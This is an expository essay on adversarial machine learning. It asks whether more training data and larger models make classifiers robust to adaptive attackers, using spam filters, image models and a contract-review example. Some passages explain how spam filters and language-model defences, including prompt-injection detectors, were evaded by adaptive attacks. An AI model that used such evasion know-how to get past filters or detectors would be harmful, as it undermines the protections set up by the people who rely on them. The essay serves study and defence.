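# Whether More Data and Larger Models Make Classifiers Robust to Adaptive Attackers

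## Classifiers and attackers who adapt

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Developers train it on labeled examples, then test it on new ones. The test shows how often the classifier will err in use, provided that the inputs in use resemble those in the test. Spam filters, fraud detectors and the filters that companies put around language models do not meet this condition, because some of the people who write the inputs profit from errors and look for them. The same can happen in technology-assisted review, the use of a trained classifier to find relevant documents in litigation. Researchers call the study of such cases adversarial machine learning. More training data and larger models usually reduce the error rate on ordinary inputs, but that improvement does not show whether they also stop someone who searches for the remaining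 errors.

A company might receive a few thousand supplier contracts a year, along with related emails. It trains a classifier to flag any document with an automatic-renewal clause so that a lawyer sees the clause before anyone signs. Most suppliers don't care how well the classifier performs. A few would prefer that the clause went unread, and because they write their own documents, they can try to word it so that the classifier misses it.

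Classifiers of this sort usually compute a score for each document and flag it if the score exceeds a decision threshold. In naive Bayes, the method behind many early spam filters, the score is the sum of the weights of the document's words. A word's weight is positive if it appears more often in documents that should be flagged and negative if it appears more often in the others. A false positive is a harmless contract sent to the lawyer unnecessarily, and a false negative is a renewal clause that goes unflagged and unread. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off. If one contract in a thousand contains the clause, a program that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time even though it misses every such clause.

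### What the attacker may change, know and spend

No classifier withstands an attacker who can do anything, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model that states what the attacker can change, what they know, and what resources they can use.

The perturbation set contains all the altered versions of an input that the threat model allows. For images, researchers often use every picture whose pixels differ from the original by less than some small amount. Text has no comparably simple measure. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, survey attacks on text and break each one into a goal, a list of permitted changes (synonyms, typing errors, look-alike letters), a search method, and constraints that the result must meet. In the contract example, the main constraint is legal. The supplier may reword the renewal clause or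 add paragraphs around it, but the clause must still bind the company for the attack to be worthwhile. Such a constraint is hard to specify for a computer. Even synonym lists, Roth and colleagues point out, often supply a word in the wrong sense. Any figure for the robustness of a text classifier therefore depends on a rough approximation of which texts have the same meaning.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores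 or only its final answer. For example, a supplier who learns that his contract scored 0.52 against a threshold of 0.50 knows much more than one who learns only that a lawyer has questions about it.

An attacker's resources include money, computing time and queries. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how many resources it takes to break. This is a sensible convention for testing a defence, but it can overstate the danger to a company whose opponents have neither the skill nor the patience for such an attack.

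If the company replaces its classifier with a language model that reads the contract and reports on it, the supplier gains another way to attack. It can use prompt injection, which means placing text in the contract to make the model follow the supplier's instructions. A common defense is a detector, a separate classifier that flags hostile inputs before or after the main model runs. The detector has its own threshold, and it too can miss attacks or flag harmless inputs. NIST warns that attackers can also defeat detectors, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

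### Average case and worst case

Write f for the classifier, x for a document, y for its correct label, and L for a loss that equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. The ordinary risk is the average loss over documents as they normally arrive:

R(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Now write B(x) for the perturbation set of x. The robust risk is the average of the worst loss that the attacker can cause:

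R_rob(f) = E[ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in B(x) ]

The only change is the maximum inside the average, which means that the attacker chooses the version of each randomly drawn document. With this loss, standard accuracy (the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier gets right) is 1 − R(f), and robust accuracy (the share it gets right under every allowed alteration) is 1 − R_rob(f). Robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy because B(x) includes the unaltered document.

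Robust accuracy can be far lower than accuracy on randomly drawn variants. If every contract has 1,000 permitted variants and the classifier judges 999 of them correctly, a tester who draws variants at random will measure an accuracy of 99.9%. The robust accuracy is zero, because every contract has one variant that the classifier misjudges.

Nobody can check every rewording of a real contract, so researchers estimate a classifier's robust accuracy by attacking it. They report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the wrong answer he wants. This method can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it, because each success proves that a bad variant exists, while a failure may only mean that the attack was weak. If the measured robust accuracy is 80%, the true figure is at most 80%.

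The worst case may be too pessimistic a standard, because real attacks may be much weaker than the maximum in the formula. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector that passes pages it is unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to evade detection. The alterations were crude (cropping, masking and blurring), with no sign of mathematical optimisation. But the sample included only pages the detector was unsure about, so any that fooled it outright would not have appeared.

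### Who moves last

A company that deploys a classifier commits itself to a rule. The supplier can then search that rule for gaps until his budget runs out. If he had to commit to a fixed list of tricks first, the company could solve the problem by collecting the list and training on it.

A static attack is a fixed set of hostile inputs chosen without regard to the defence under test, which gives the defender an advantage. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences for language models. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

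The idea of treating classification as a game in which players move in turn goes back at least to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). The paper assigned the spammer a penalty for each change to a message and a reward for each message that got through, so he altered a message only when the reward exceeded the penalty. The data included 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 after the spammer, who knew the filter's weights, altered his messages. He could add up to 20 words to each one for a total penalty below his reward. The filter's false positives stayed at two, so a test on legitimate mail would not have revealed the failure.

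Dalvi and colleagues next built a filter that inferred which messages the spammer would have disguised and how. It missed 93 spam messages, about as many as before the attack, and had no false positives. But the spammer in that round did not know that the filter had changed. When the researchers continued the game and let the spammer learn afresh from the filter's outputs after each round, the two sides never settled, and the filter's performance swung between two levels. Words that the spammer overused stopped being evidence of legitimate mail, so he dropped them, and they then started to become evidence of it again.

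### A thousand tries

Suppose that each variant of the renewal contract evades the classifier with probability 0.001, and that the tries are independent. The chance that a thousand tries all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. So at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

If each independent try has a 0.001 probability of evading a classifier, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries and a 95% chance in 3,000. If a better classifier cuts that probability to 0.0001, he needs 10,000 tries to reach 63%. That tenfold increase may matter little to him if software makes the tries and each costs a fraction of a cent.

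Real tries are not independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the attacker's overall chance of success. Variants of one contract share most of their text, so they tend to pass or fail together. In an extreme case, every variant of one contract in a thousand evades the classifier, and no variant of any other contract does. The average chance per try is still 0.001, but a thousand tries on a given contract succeed only 0.1% of the time. At the opposite extreme, exactly one variant in each thousand evades the classifier, so an attacker who tries all thousand is certain to find it.

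Both effects appear in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), by Daniel Lowd of the University of Washington and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research. Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter's weights and let him learn only whether a test message got through. In 16.3% of runs against a naive Bayes filter, and 27.6% against a filter of another type, the search could not start because other features had settled the verdict and no change to the words in the message body could flip it. More tries of the same sort would not have helped, but the researchers thought a different pair of starting messages probably would have.

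In more than half of the runs where the search did start, the spammer found a disguise that needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. Lowd and Meek also proved that if a filter adds up weights on yes-or-no features and every change counts equally, such a search always ends with a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, whereas trying every combination would take exponentially many.

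These attacks are fast because the attacker gets feedback. A blind attacker who wants ten helpful words from a dictionary of 23,000 must guess a whole combination at once. An attacker with feedback can start from a message that the filter only just blocks, test the words one at a time, and use each result to choose the next message. Seeing the filter's scores helps more, because he can then tell whether a failed attempt came close. An attacker with white-box access can do better still. Roth and colleagues describe how he can use the gradient, the rate at which the loss responds to each part of the input, to estimate the effects of many changes from one calculation.

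In a second study that year, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how much feedback helps an attacker. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) reports the same result from 2004. Informed guesses did better. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the number of test queries in brackets.

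| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess without feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Quick search with feedback | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Thorough search with feedback | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Making sixty thousand queries is worthwhile for a spammer who will reuse the word list on ten million messages, but impractical for a supplier who sends three contracts a year. The supplier could instead work out an attack on a substitute model. NIST notes that such attacks often transfer to the real target, and that researchers evaded Proofpoint's commercial email filter by training a copy and studying it. For image classifiers, NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

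### From spam filters to images

Like naive Bayes, the maximum entropy filter in that table adds up word weights, but its training fits the weights directly to the task of telling spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek trained both filters on the same 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. With the false positive rate fixed at 10%, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But under the thorough search, getting spam past it took only nine added words, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter had put large weights on a few informative words, so an attacker who could find those words needed to add very few of them. Two filters on one data set can't establish a general law, but they do show that a gain in standard accuracy can come with a loss of robustness.

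The same study contains the best early evidence that data can help. Lowd and Meek added several thousand attacked messages to the training set, gave them extra weight, and retrained. Before retraining, the attacks had made the maximum entropy filter block over 99% less spam. Afterwards, both filters blocked about as much as they had before any attack. But the retrained filters were tested on the kind of attack they had just trained on, and the spammer had no chance to adapt. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that a filter's owner could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

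Work on images published in 2013 and 2014 suggested that these failures were not due only to the crudeness of filters that add up word weights. Two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently used gradients to compute alterations that would mislead a classifier, given full access to the model. Szegedy's group applied the method to deep neural networks, which are far more complicated than a spam filter, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. The change was often too small for a person to see. The group named the altered images adversarial examples, and a large literature of attacks and defences followed.

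That literature bears on three claims, each of which would save the company in the example a lot of work if true. The first is that enough labelled contracts will close the gap between standard and robust accuracy without further effort. A more demanding version adds adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked inputs generated against it as it learns. The second is that a larger model is enough, because it can represent a finer boundary between the documents to flag and the rest, leaving suppliers fewer gaps to find. The third is that a well-tested fixed defence is enough, so a filter that has withstood every known attack can stay unchanged while suppliers go on writing contracts.

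## Theorems on training data and on accuracy

Whether enough labelled contracts would close the gap between standard and robust accuracy is partly a mathematical question. A learner's sample complexity is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error rate. The mathematical question is how much larger that number becomes if the error rate has to stay low under attack. A theorem can answer this for every learning method, including those not yet invented, but only for the kind of data it assumes, and researchers have mostly assumed very simple kinds.

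### One example against a hundred

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, worked out both numbers for data that fall into two overlapping clouds. An input is a list of d numbers, its features. A coin toss decides the label y, which is +1 or −1, and the features follow from

x = yθ + noise

θ is a fixed list of d numbers that the learner does not know. Its Euclidean length is √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each feature is drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell curve), whose standard deviation σ can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d.

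Suppose that d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A single feature would then give the correct label only 58% of the time. The learner multiplies its one labelled example by the label and uses the result as a list of weights. To classify a new input, it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and takes the sign of the sum. Although the weights are mostly noise, θ is present in both the weights and the new input, and over 10,000 features it contributes about 10,000 to the sum, always in the direction of the correct label. The noise terms have random signs and largely cancel, leaving a typical total of about 2,600. The sum therefore has the wrong sign for fewer than one input in a thousand.

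An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.25, a twentieth of the noise, does best by pushing every feature against the sign of its weight. This lowers the sum by ε times the total size of the weights. The noise in the weights no longer cancels, because he follows each sign separately. The average weight is about 4 in size, so he can take roughly 10,200 off a signal of 10,000, and robust accuracy falls to just under half. One example isn't enough to find a robust rule, although such a rule exists. If the learner had known θ and used it as the weights, the attacker could have taken off only 2,500, and the rule would almost never have failed.

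Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a classifier with these averaged weights has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, once n is on the order of ε²√d. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better than guessing on robust error if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d. In 10,000 dimensions √d is 100, so robust learning takes about 100 times as much data as standard learning, ignoring the constants and the logarithm.

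The constants matter, though, because the upper bound covers attacks up to ε = 1/4, and multiplying the 100 by the square of 1/4 reduces it to about 6. In the example above, four training examples are enough for a robust accuracy above 99.9%. The theorem is better read as a statement about how the data requirement grows. If the number of features rises a hundredfold and the noise grows with it as the model allows, robust accuracy requires ten times as much data, while one example is still enough for standard accuracy.

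The lower bound holds for any learning algorithm and any model size. The proof assumes that θ is drawn at random, so the learner knows nothing about it in advance. After n examples, the learner can infer at most that new positive inputs are distributed around some point z, and that new negative inputs have the same distribution around −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε in size, the attacker can subtract z from every positive input and add z to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centered at the origin, and any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The entries of z are about √n/σ in size, and the largest of d such entries is bigger by a factor of roughly √(2 log d). The attack therefore works while n is below about ε²σ² / (2 log d), where σ² is proportional to √d.

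This attacker needs the training examples to compute z, but doesn't need the classifier. One fixed shift for each class defeats every algorithm trained on those examples. The lower bound holds even though this attacker is weaker than the adaptive attacker.

In the same paper's second artificial data set, every feature is either +1 or −1 and agrees with a fixed pattern for its class slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for standard accuracy. Here it is also enough for robust accuracy if the attacker can shift each feature by less than 1, because a program can undo the attack by rounding every feature back to +1 or −1. Schmidt and colleagues think this helps to explain why researchers had more success defending classifiers of handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, than classifiers of photographs. When they added a rounding step to a neural network,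 it needed far less data to become robust on digits, but there was no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

Rounding can't undo a supplier's changes to a contract, because he adds or deletes whole words. So contracts don't belong to the easy case, even though words are also either present or absent.

It is unclear how far the lower bound applies to real data. Real images may be less noisy than the model assumes, and a designer who knows something about θ can build that knowledge into the program. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the gap to a broader family of Gaussian models, but these are still very different from text data. Schmidt and colleagues did observe the poor generalization under attack that their theory predicts. An adversarially trained network fitted its CIFAR-10 training images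 fully even under attack, but got only 47% of attacked test images right, against about 87% of unattacked ones.

### Data without labels

Labels are often the expensive part of a data set. The company in the example may have a hundred thousand old contracts on its servers and a lawyer who has time to label two thousand. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that, in the Gaussian model, the extra examples needed for robustness can be unlabeled.

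Their method is self-training. The learner first trains on the labelled examples and gets a rule that is fairly accurate but not robust. It uses this rule to guess labels for the unlabelled examples, then trains again on the guesses. If a third of the guesses are wrong, they cancel half of the right ones in the average, which leaves θ at a third of its proper size. This doesn't change the classifier's answers, because they depend only on the direction of the weights. The noise in the average shrinks as the number of examples grows.

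Carmon and colleagues write n₀ for the number of labels that suffice for modest standard accuracy. Their guarantee of a robust error of at most one in a thousand requires 4n₀ε²√(d/n₀) examples if all are labelled, and 288n₀ε²√(d/n₀) if only n₀ are labelled. The second case requires 72 times as many examples but far fewer labels when d is large. Both amounts are sufficient but not necessarily the minimum, so the true ratio may be smaller. Two other 2019 papers, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, reach much the same conclusion for data of this type.

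The unlabelled data have to be relevant. If only a fraction α of them come from the two clouds and the rest are pure noise, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant examples. When one document in ten is relevant, it needs ten times as many relevant documents, and so a hundred times as many documents in total. A company that adds its whole email archive to its contracts could easily have a relevant fraction this small.

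Carmon and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs, adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10 and combining self-training with adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose to 62.5%, from 55.4% for the best comparable method without the extra images, and standard accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The robust accuracies were measured by running attacks, so they are upper limits on the true values. When other researchers restarted the attack on a rival model a thousand times, its measured robust accuracy fell from 57.4% to 52.9%, though they used only a tenth of the test set.

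The control in that experiment is more informative for the company than any of the theorems. Self-training on the same images without adversarial training gave a standard accuracy of 96.4%, the highest in the comparison, but a robust accuracy of zero. Eleven times as much data produced no measurable robustness until the training procedure targeted it.

### Guarantees for any distribution

The Gaussian model covers one family of distributions. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) asked what a learner can guarantee for any distribution. Their answer depends on the VC dimension of a class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For linear rules, it is about the number of weights. In ordinary learning, a class is learnable from examples exactly when its VC dimension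 is finite, and picking the rule with the fewest training errors is enough to learn it.

Montasser and colleagues prove that finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, for any perturbation set. With enough examples, the learner's robust error gets arbitrarily close to that of the best rule in the class. However, the learner may have to produce a rule from outside the class, which is called improper learning.

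A small construction shows why. It consists of m contracts that belong in the same category, each with its own set of permitted variants, and a class of rules that all judge the original contracts correctly. The rules may misjudge variants, but no two rules misjudge the same one. For every subset of the contracts, some rule fails under attack on exactly that subset, yet the VC dimension of the class is at most 1. A learner can discard the rules that fail on its training contracts, but it learns nothing about where the remaining rules fail among the other contracts. If it must choose one rule, it may choose badly, whereas a majority vote of three rules is always right because at most one of them misjudges any given variant.

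Montasser and colleagues extend this construction to a class of VC dimension 1 that no learner can learn robustly if it must choose its rule from the class. For any such learner and any sample size, there is a distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although the class contains a rule with zero robust error. One such learner chooses the rule in the class that does best on attacked training examples, and adversarial training approximates that choice.

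The 2019 paper's bound for the learner that does succeed allows the number of examples to grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduces this growth to linear with a much simpler method. The learner draws many random subsamples of the training data, finds the rule with the fewest robust errors on each, and combines these rules by vote. If some rule in the class has no robust error, the vote's robust error is on the order of the VC dimension divided by the number of examples.

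A guarantee for linear rules with 10,000 weights that holds for every distribution takes on the order of 10,000 examples, with or without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues' result is consistent with this because it concerns a Gaussian model that is unusually easy to learn. In that model, ordinary learning needs only one example, while robust learning needs more than that but still fewer than in the worst case.

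Some of the difficulty may shift from data to computing. The number of subsamples depends on the dual VC dimension, which for some classes is almost 2^(d+1), where d is the VC dimension. If d is 20, that means about two million rounds of robust training. Montasser proves that for such classes, a learner that gets its rules only from robust training can fail with fewer rounds, no matter how much data it has. This problem does not arise for linear rules, because their two dimensions are about equal. The guarantee also assumes that each round finds the best rule under the worst alterations, but adversarial training searches for bad alterations and can miss some.

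When no rule in the class is perfect, all these guarantees are relative to the best rule available, which is their most serious limit for the company. If the best rule has a robust error of 40%, the learner's robust error will approach 40%.

### When more data widens a gap

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove that this loss can grow with more training data, although one would expect it to shrink. They study Gaussian data and data with two-valued features, under attacks that change each feature by a limited amount, and compare the test error of an adversarially trained model with that of an ordinary one. In some settings the difference increases with more data, and they work out whether and when further data will start to reduce it. They saw the same pattern in experiments with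 linear regression.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied the adversarially trained model itself and found that more data can help it, hurt it or produce "double descent", in which the error falls, rises and then falls again. These results do not prove that more data make classifiers less robust, because the gap that Chen and colleagues study is in the error on unattacked inputs, and a model can fall further behind on those without losing any robust accuracy.

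Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern in neural networks in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits. The benefit faded as images were added, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than ordinary ones. Tsipras and colleagues proposed an explanation under which no amount of data would close this gap.

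### Why 99% can mean 19%

In this model, an input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches y 51% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 matches y 99.9% of the time. A learner trained for standard accuracy will therefore use the weak features and gain little from the strong one.

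An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, cannot disguise the strong feature, which is +1 or −1. But the attacker can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, and their average gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time.

The theorem says that every accurate classifier has this problem, whatever its size or training. To see why, sort inputs by whether the strong feature agrees or conflicts with the class that the weak features resemble. Without an attack, the weak features come from the true class, so the two agree on 95% of inputs and conflict on 5%. Let a be the share of agreeing inputs on which the classifier goes against the weak features, and let c be the share for conflicting inputs. Going against the weak features is always a mistake here, so

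standard error = 0.95a + 0.05c

Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class. The strong feature is still right 95% of the time, so 95% of inputs are now conflicting. The classifier is right only if it goes against the weak features, which gives

accuracy under attack = 0.95c + 0.05a

If the standard error is 1%, then *c* can be at most 0.2, because 0.2 times 5% of inputs is 1%. Accuracy under attack is then at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. Raising *a* above zero would force *c* down and lower the total. For a general *p* of at least one half and a standard error of *δ*, the same steps give an upper bound of *δp*/(1 − *p*).

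| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy when p = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the figures in the last row of the table. Raising ordinary accuracy from that level to 99% removes four-fifths of the ordinary errors but lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points.

For a data distribution studied by Tsipras and colleagues, more data doesn't make standard training robust. Even with full knowledge of the distribution, a standard linear method has a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training of the same method produces a classifier that doesn't use the weakly predictive features and gets 95% on both measures. Separate theorems address how large a model must be to represent a robust rule.

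In the contract example, the strong feature might be the wording that makes the renewal binding. The weak ones might be habits of layout and vocabulary that happen to be common among suppliers who use such clauses. The supplier can change his layout without losing anything. But a feature is safe only if the attacker can't change it, however well it predicts. The words that Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter relied on predicted well, but a spammer could add any of them.

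Tsipras and colleagues tested this idea on images of the digits 5 and 7. They trained a linear classifier without attacked examples, using only the pixels that correlated well with the label. With few enough pixels, it was more robust than an adversarially trained classifier. As they added less correlated pixels, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. A company that knows which features its suppliers can't alter could train a classifier on only those features, if such features exist and are informative enough.

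### Whether real data force the trade-off

Robust error has two parts. Some inputs are wrong before anyone touches them, and others are right until the attacker alters them. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call these the natural error and the boundary error, because inputs of the second kind lie close to the classifier's decision boundary:

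robust error = natural error + boundary error

In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has a natural error of 1% and a boundary error of at least 80%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a natural error of 5% and no boundary error. Splitting the error this way lets a developer penalise the two parts separately in training and choose how much weight each gets. It also makes the results on unlabelled data less surprising, because a developer needs labels to find natural errors but not to check whether small alterations change a classifier's answer. The method that Carmon and colleagues used penalises such changes.

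The equation does not imply that lowering one part must raise the other. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that no such trade-off is necessary for common image data sets, because images of different classes lie further apart than the alterations that researchers usually allow. If any two inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, no altered input can be within ε of both, so a rule that gives each altered input the label of the class within ε makes no errors of either kind. People seem to follow such a rule, since they recognise pictures well and small changes to the pixels don't mislead them. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models exploit fragile features that people ignore.

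I̶t is harder to measure separation than this argument suggests.

A sample drawn from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though the trade-off is proven in that model. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 3 in at least one of those features, and the test requires a difference of only 0.12. In high dimensions, a finite set of examples can look well separated even though the distributions behind them overlap completely. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers on how training data affect robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) agree that a large distance between classes helps, but they note that there is no standard way to measure it on real data sets. Even if a perfect rule exists, a learner may not find it.

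Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) attribute the trade-off to that last step. In their account, a single rule can have both the best standard accuracy and the best robust accuracy, yet adversarial training can still reduce standard accuracy because the training set is small. Training on attacked copies shifts the fitted rule towards them, and there are too few ordinary examples to keep it accurate elsewhere. On this view, the loss of accuracy should disappear with enough data, and unlabelled data should help. In the experiment by Carmon and colleagues, unlabelled images raised both standard and robust accuracy, which fits the second prediction. The experiment gives less support to the first, because with the same 550,000 images the robust model was still 6.7 points less accurate on ordinary inputs than the model trained without attacks.

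The limited-data explanation also has to account for the networks that fell behind as their training sets grew. Chen and colleagues' theorem allows for both, because in their models the gap can widen as data is added before it narrows. We can't tell from these theorems where a given collection of contracts lies on that curve.

### A perturbation set known in advance

All of these theorems take the perturbation set as given. Schmidt et al., Tsipras et al. and Chen et al. limit the change to each feature. Montasser et al. allow any perturbation set, but the learner needs that set during training to find the worst alteration of each example. The theorems also assume that the attacker can't tamper with the training data.

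For images, limiting the change to each pixel is a reasonable start, because a change that nobody can see shouldn't alter the label. But Schmidt and colleagues concede that "imperceptible" is not well defined, and Tsipras and colleagues say that the right set of allowed changes depends on the application. Xiong and colleagues found that most of the work they surveyed uses only images for its experiments and simple artificial distributions for its theorems.

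A supplier drafting a contract isn't limited to small changes to an existing document. He can write a new one, as long as the clause still binds the company. If the company trains its classifier against synonyms and typing errors, the theorems don't cover a supplier who reorganises the whole agreement.

Making the perturbation set very large for safety can leave the company with a useless classifier. Montasser and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the attacker can turn any input into any other. The best robust rule then gives the same answer to every input, so the company would flag either every contract or none.

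Another approach drops the perturbation set and lets the classifier abstain. Montasser describes a line of work in which the learner gets labelled examples from the ordinary distribution and unlabelled examples of the inputs it will have to classify, which may come from anywhere. It must make few errors on the unlabelled examples and rarely abstain on ordinary inputs. This suits a company that can collect a batch of contracts before classifying any of them. The requirement limits abstention only on ordinary documents, so if a supplier writes contracts unlike any in the training set, the classifier may abstain on all of them and leave them for a lawyer to read.

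## Theorems on model size and computing power

A classifier can be robust only if it is large enough to represent a robust rule, and a company can build it only if training finds that rule in a reasonable time. The theorems on training data are mostly about the number of examples needed, and they assume that both conditions hold. Other theorems cover the conditions themselves, some by addressing how many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) a robust model needs, and others by addressing how much computing it takes to find one or to recognise an attack.

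### The law of robustness

Suppose that a classifier scores each contract near +1 if it contains a renewal clause and near −1 if it doesn't, and flags every score above zero. The Lipschitz constant of the score f is the steepest rate at which it changes between any two inputs:

Lip(f) = max |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs x, x′

The denominator is the distance between the two inputs. If the constant is L, an attacker who starts from a contract with a score of +1 has to change the contract by a distance of at least 1/L to bring the score to zero. A small constant therefore guarantees robustness to small changes. A large constant removes that guarantee, but it doesn't prove that a successful attack exists near any particular contract.

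Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on this constant for models that fit noisy labels. Labels are noisy when the features don't fully determine them, for example because two lawyers would label the same contract differently. Take n training examples with d features each, and a model with p parameters. If the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, it has partly memorised the noise, and with high probability

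Lip(f) ≥ about √(nd/p)

The full formula also contains constants, logarithms and a factor for how closely the model fits. With a million examples and a thousand features, nd is a billion, and the formula without those extra factors gives:

| Parameters | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about 32 |
| 10 million | about 10 |
| 100 million | about 3 |
| 1 billion | about 1 |

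A million parameters are enough to fit a million labels, because a million equations can generally be solved with a million unknowns. Fitting the labels smoothly takes a thousand times as many parameters. The theorem scales the inputs so that two typical ones are a little more than 1 apart. The guarantee covers most of that distance with a constant of 1, but only a small fraction of it with a constant of 32.

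The proof uses a property of many high-dimensional distributions that mathematicians call isoperimetry: a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The probability that the score differs from its average by t or more is at most

2 exp(−dt² / 2cL²)

where c depends on the distribution and equals 1 for a suitably scaled Gaussian. A score that is +1 on some contracts and −1 on others must differ from its average by at least 1 on one of the two groups. With d = 1,000 and L = 1, the probability of such a difference is at most 2e⁻⁵⁰⁰. With L = 32 the formula gives a number above 1, which rules out nothing.

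If coin tosses decide the labels, any one function with constant L fits all n of them with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so the probability that at least one of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is negligible unless p is at least nd/L², and rearranging gives the law. In the full proof, the noise in real labels plays the role of the coin tosses.

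The argument covers every setting of the parameters at once, so a better training method can't avoid the bound. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation, in which developers train a large network and then train a small one to imitate it, improves the bound for the small network by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large one.

### How far the law reaches

The figures in the table depend heavily on the law's constants. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) works these out explicitly, without trying to optimize them. With its values, the proven minimum Lipschitz constant for a million parameters is at most about 0.03, a thousand times lower than the table's 32. The law is more reliable for how the minimum changes with model size, since a hundred times as many parameters allow a Lipschitz constant a tenth as large.

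Peter extends that rate to several kinds of data that the original theorem excluded, including examples that depend on one another. The original theorem also limits the size of the parameters. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes this limit for two-layer networks of a common type, but weakens the result by one logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that the theorem needs some limit for three-layer networks.

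A more practical limitation is that the Lipschitz constant describes the classifier's steepest point, which may be far from any real contract. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg et al., 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary. According to Peter's summary, this distance is at most on the order of p/(n√d) for a classifier that fits all n examples, where p ≥ n measures the size of the class of classifiers. A larger class again permits more robustness, though at a different rate.

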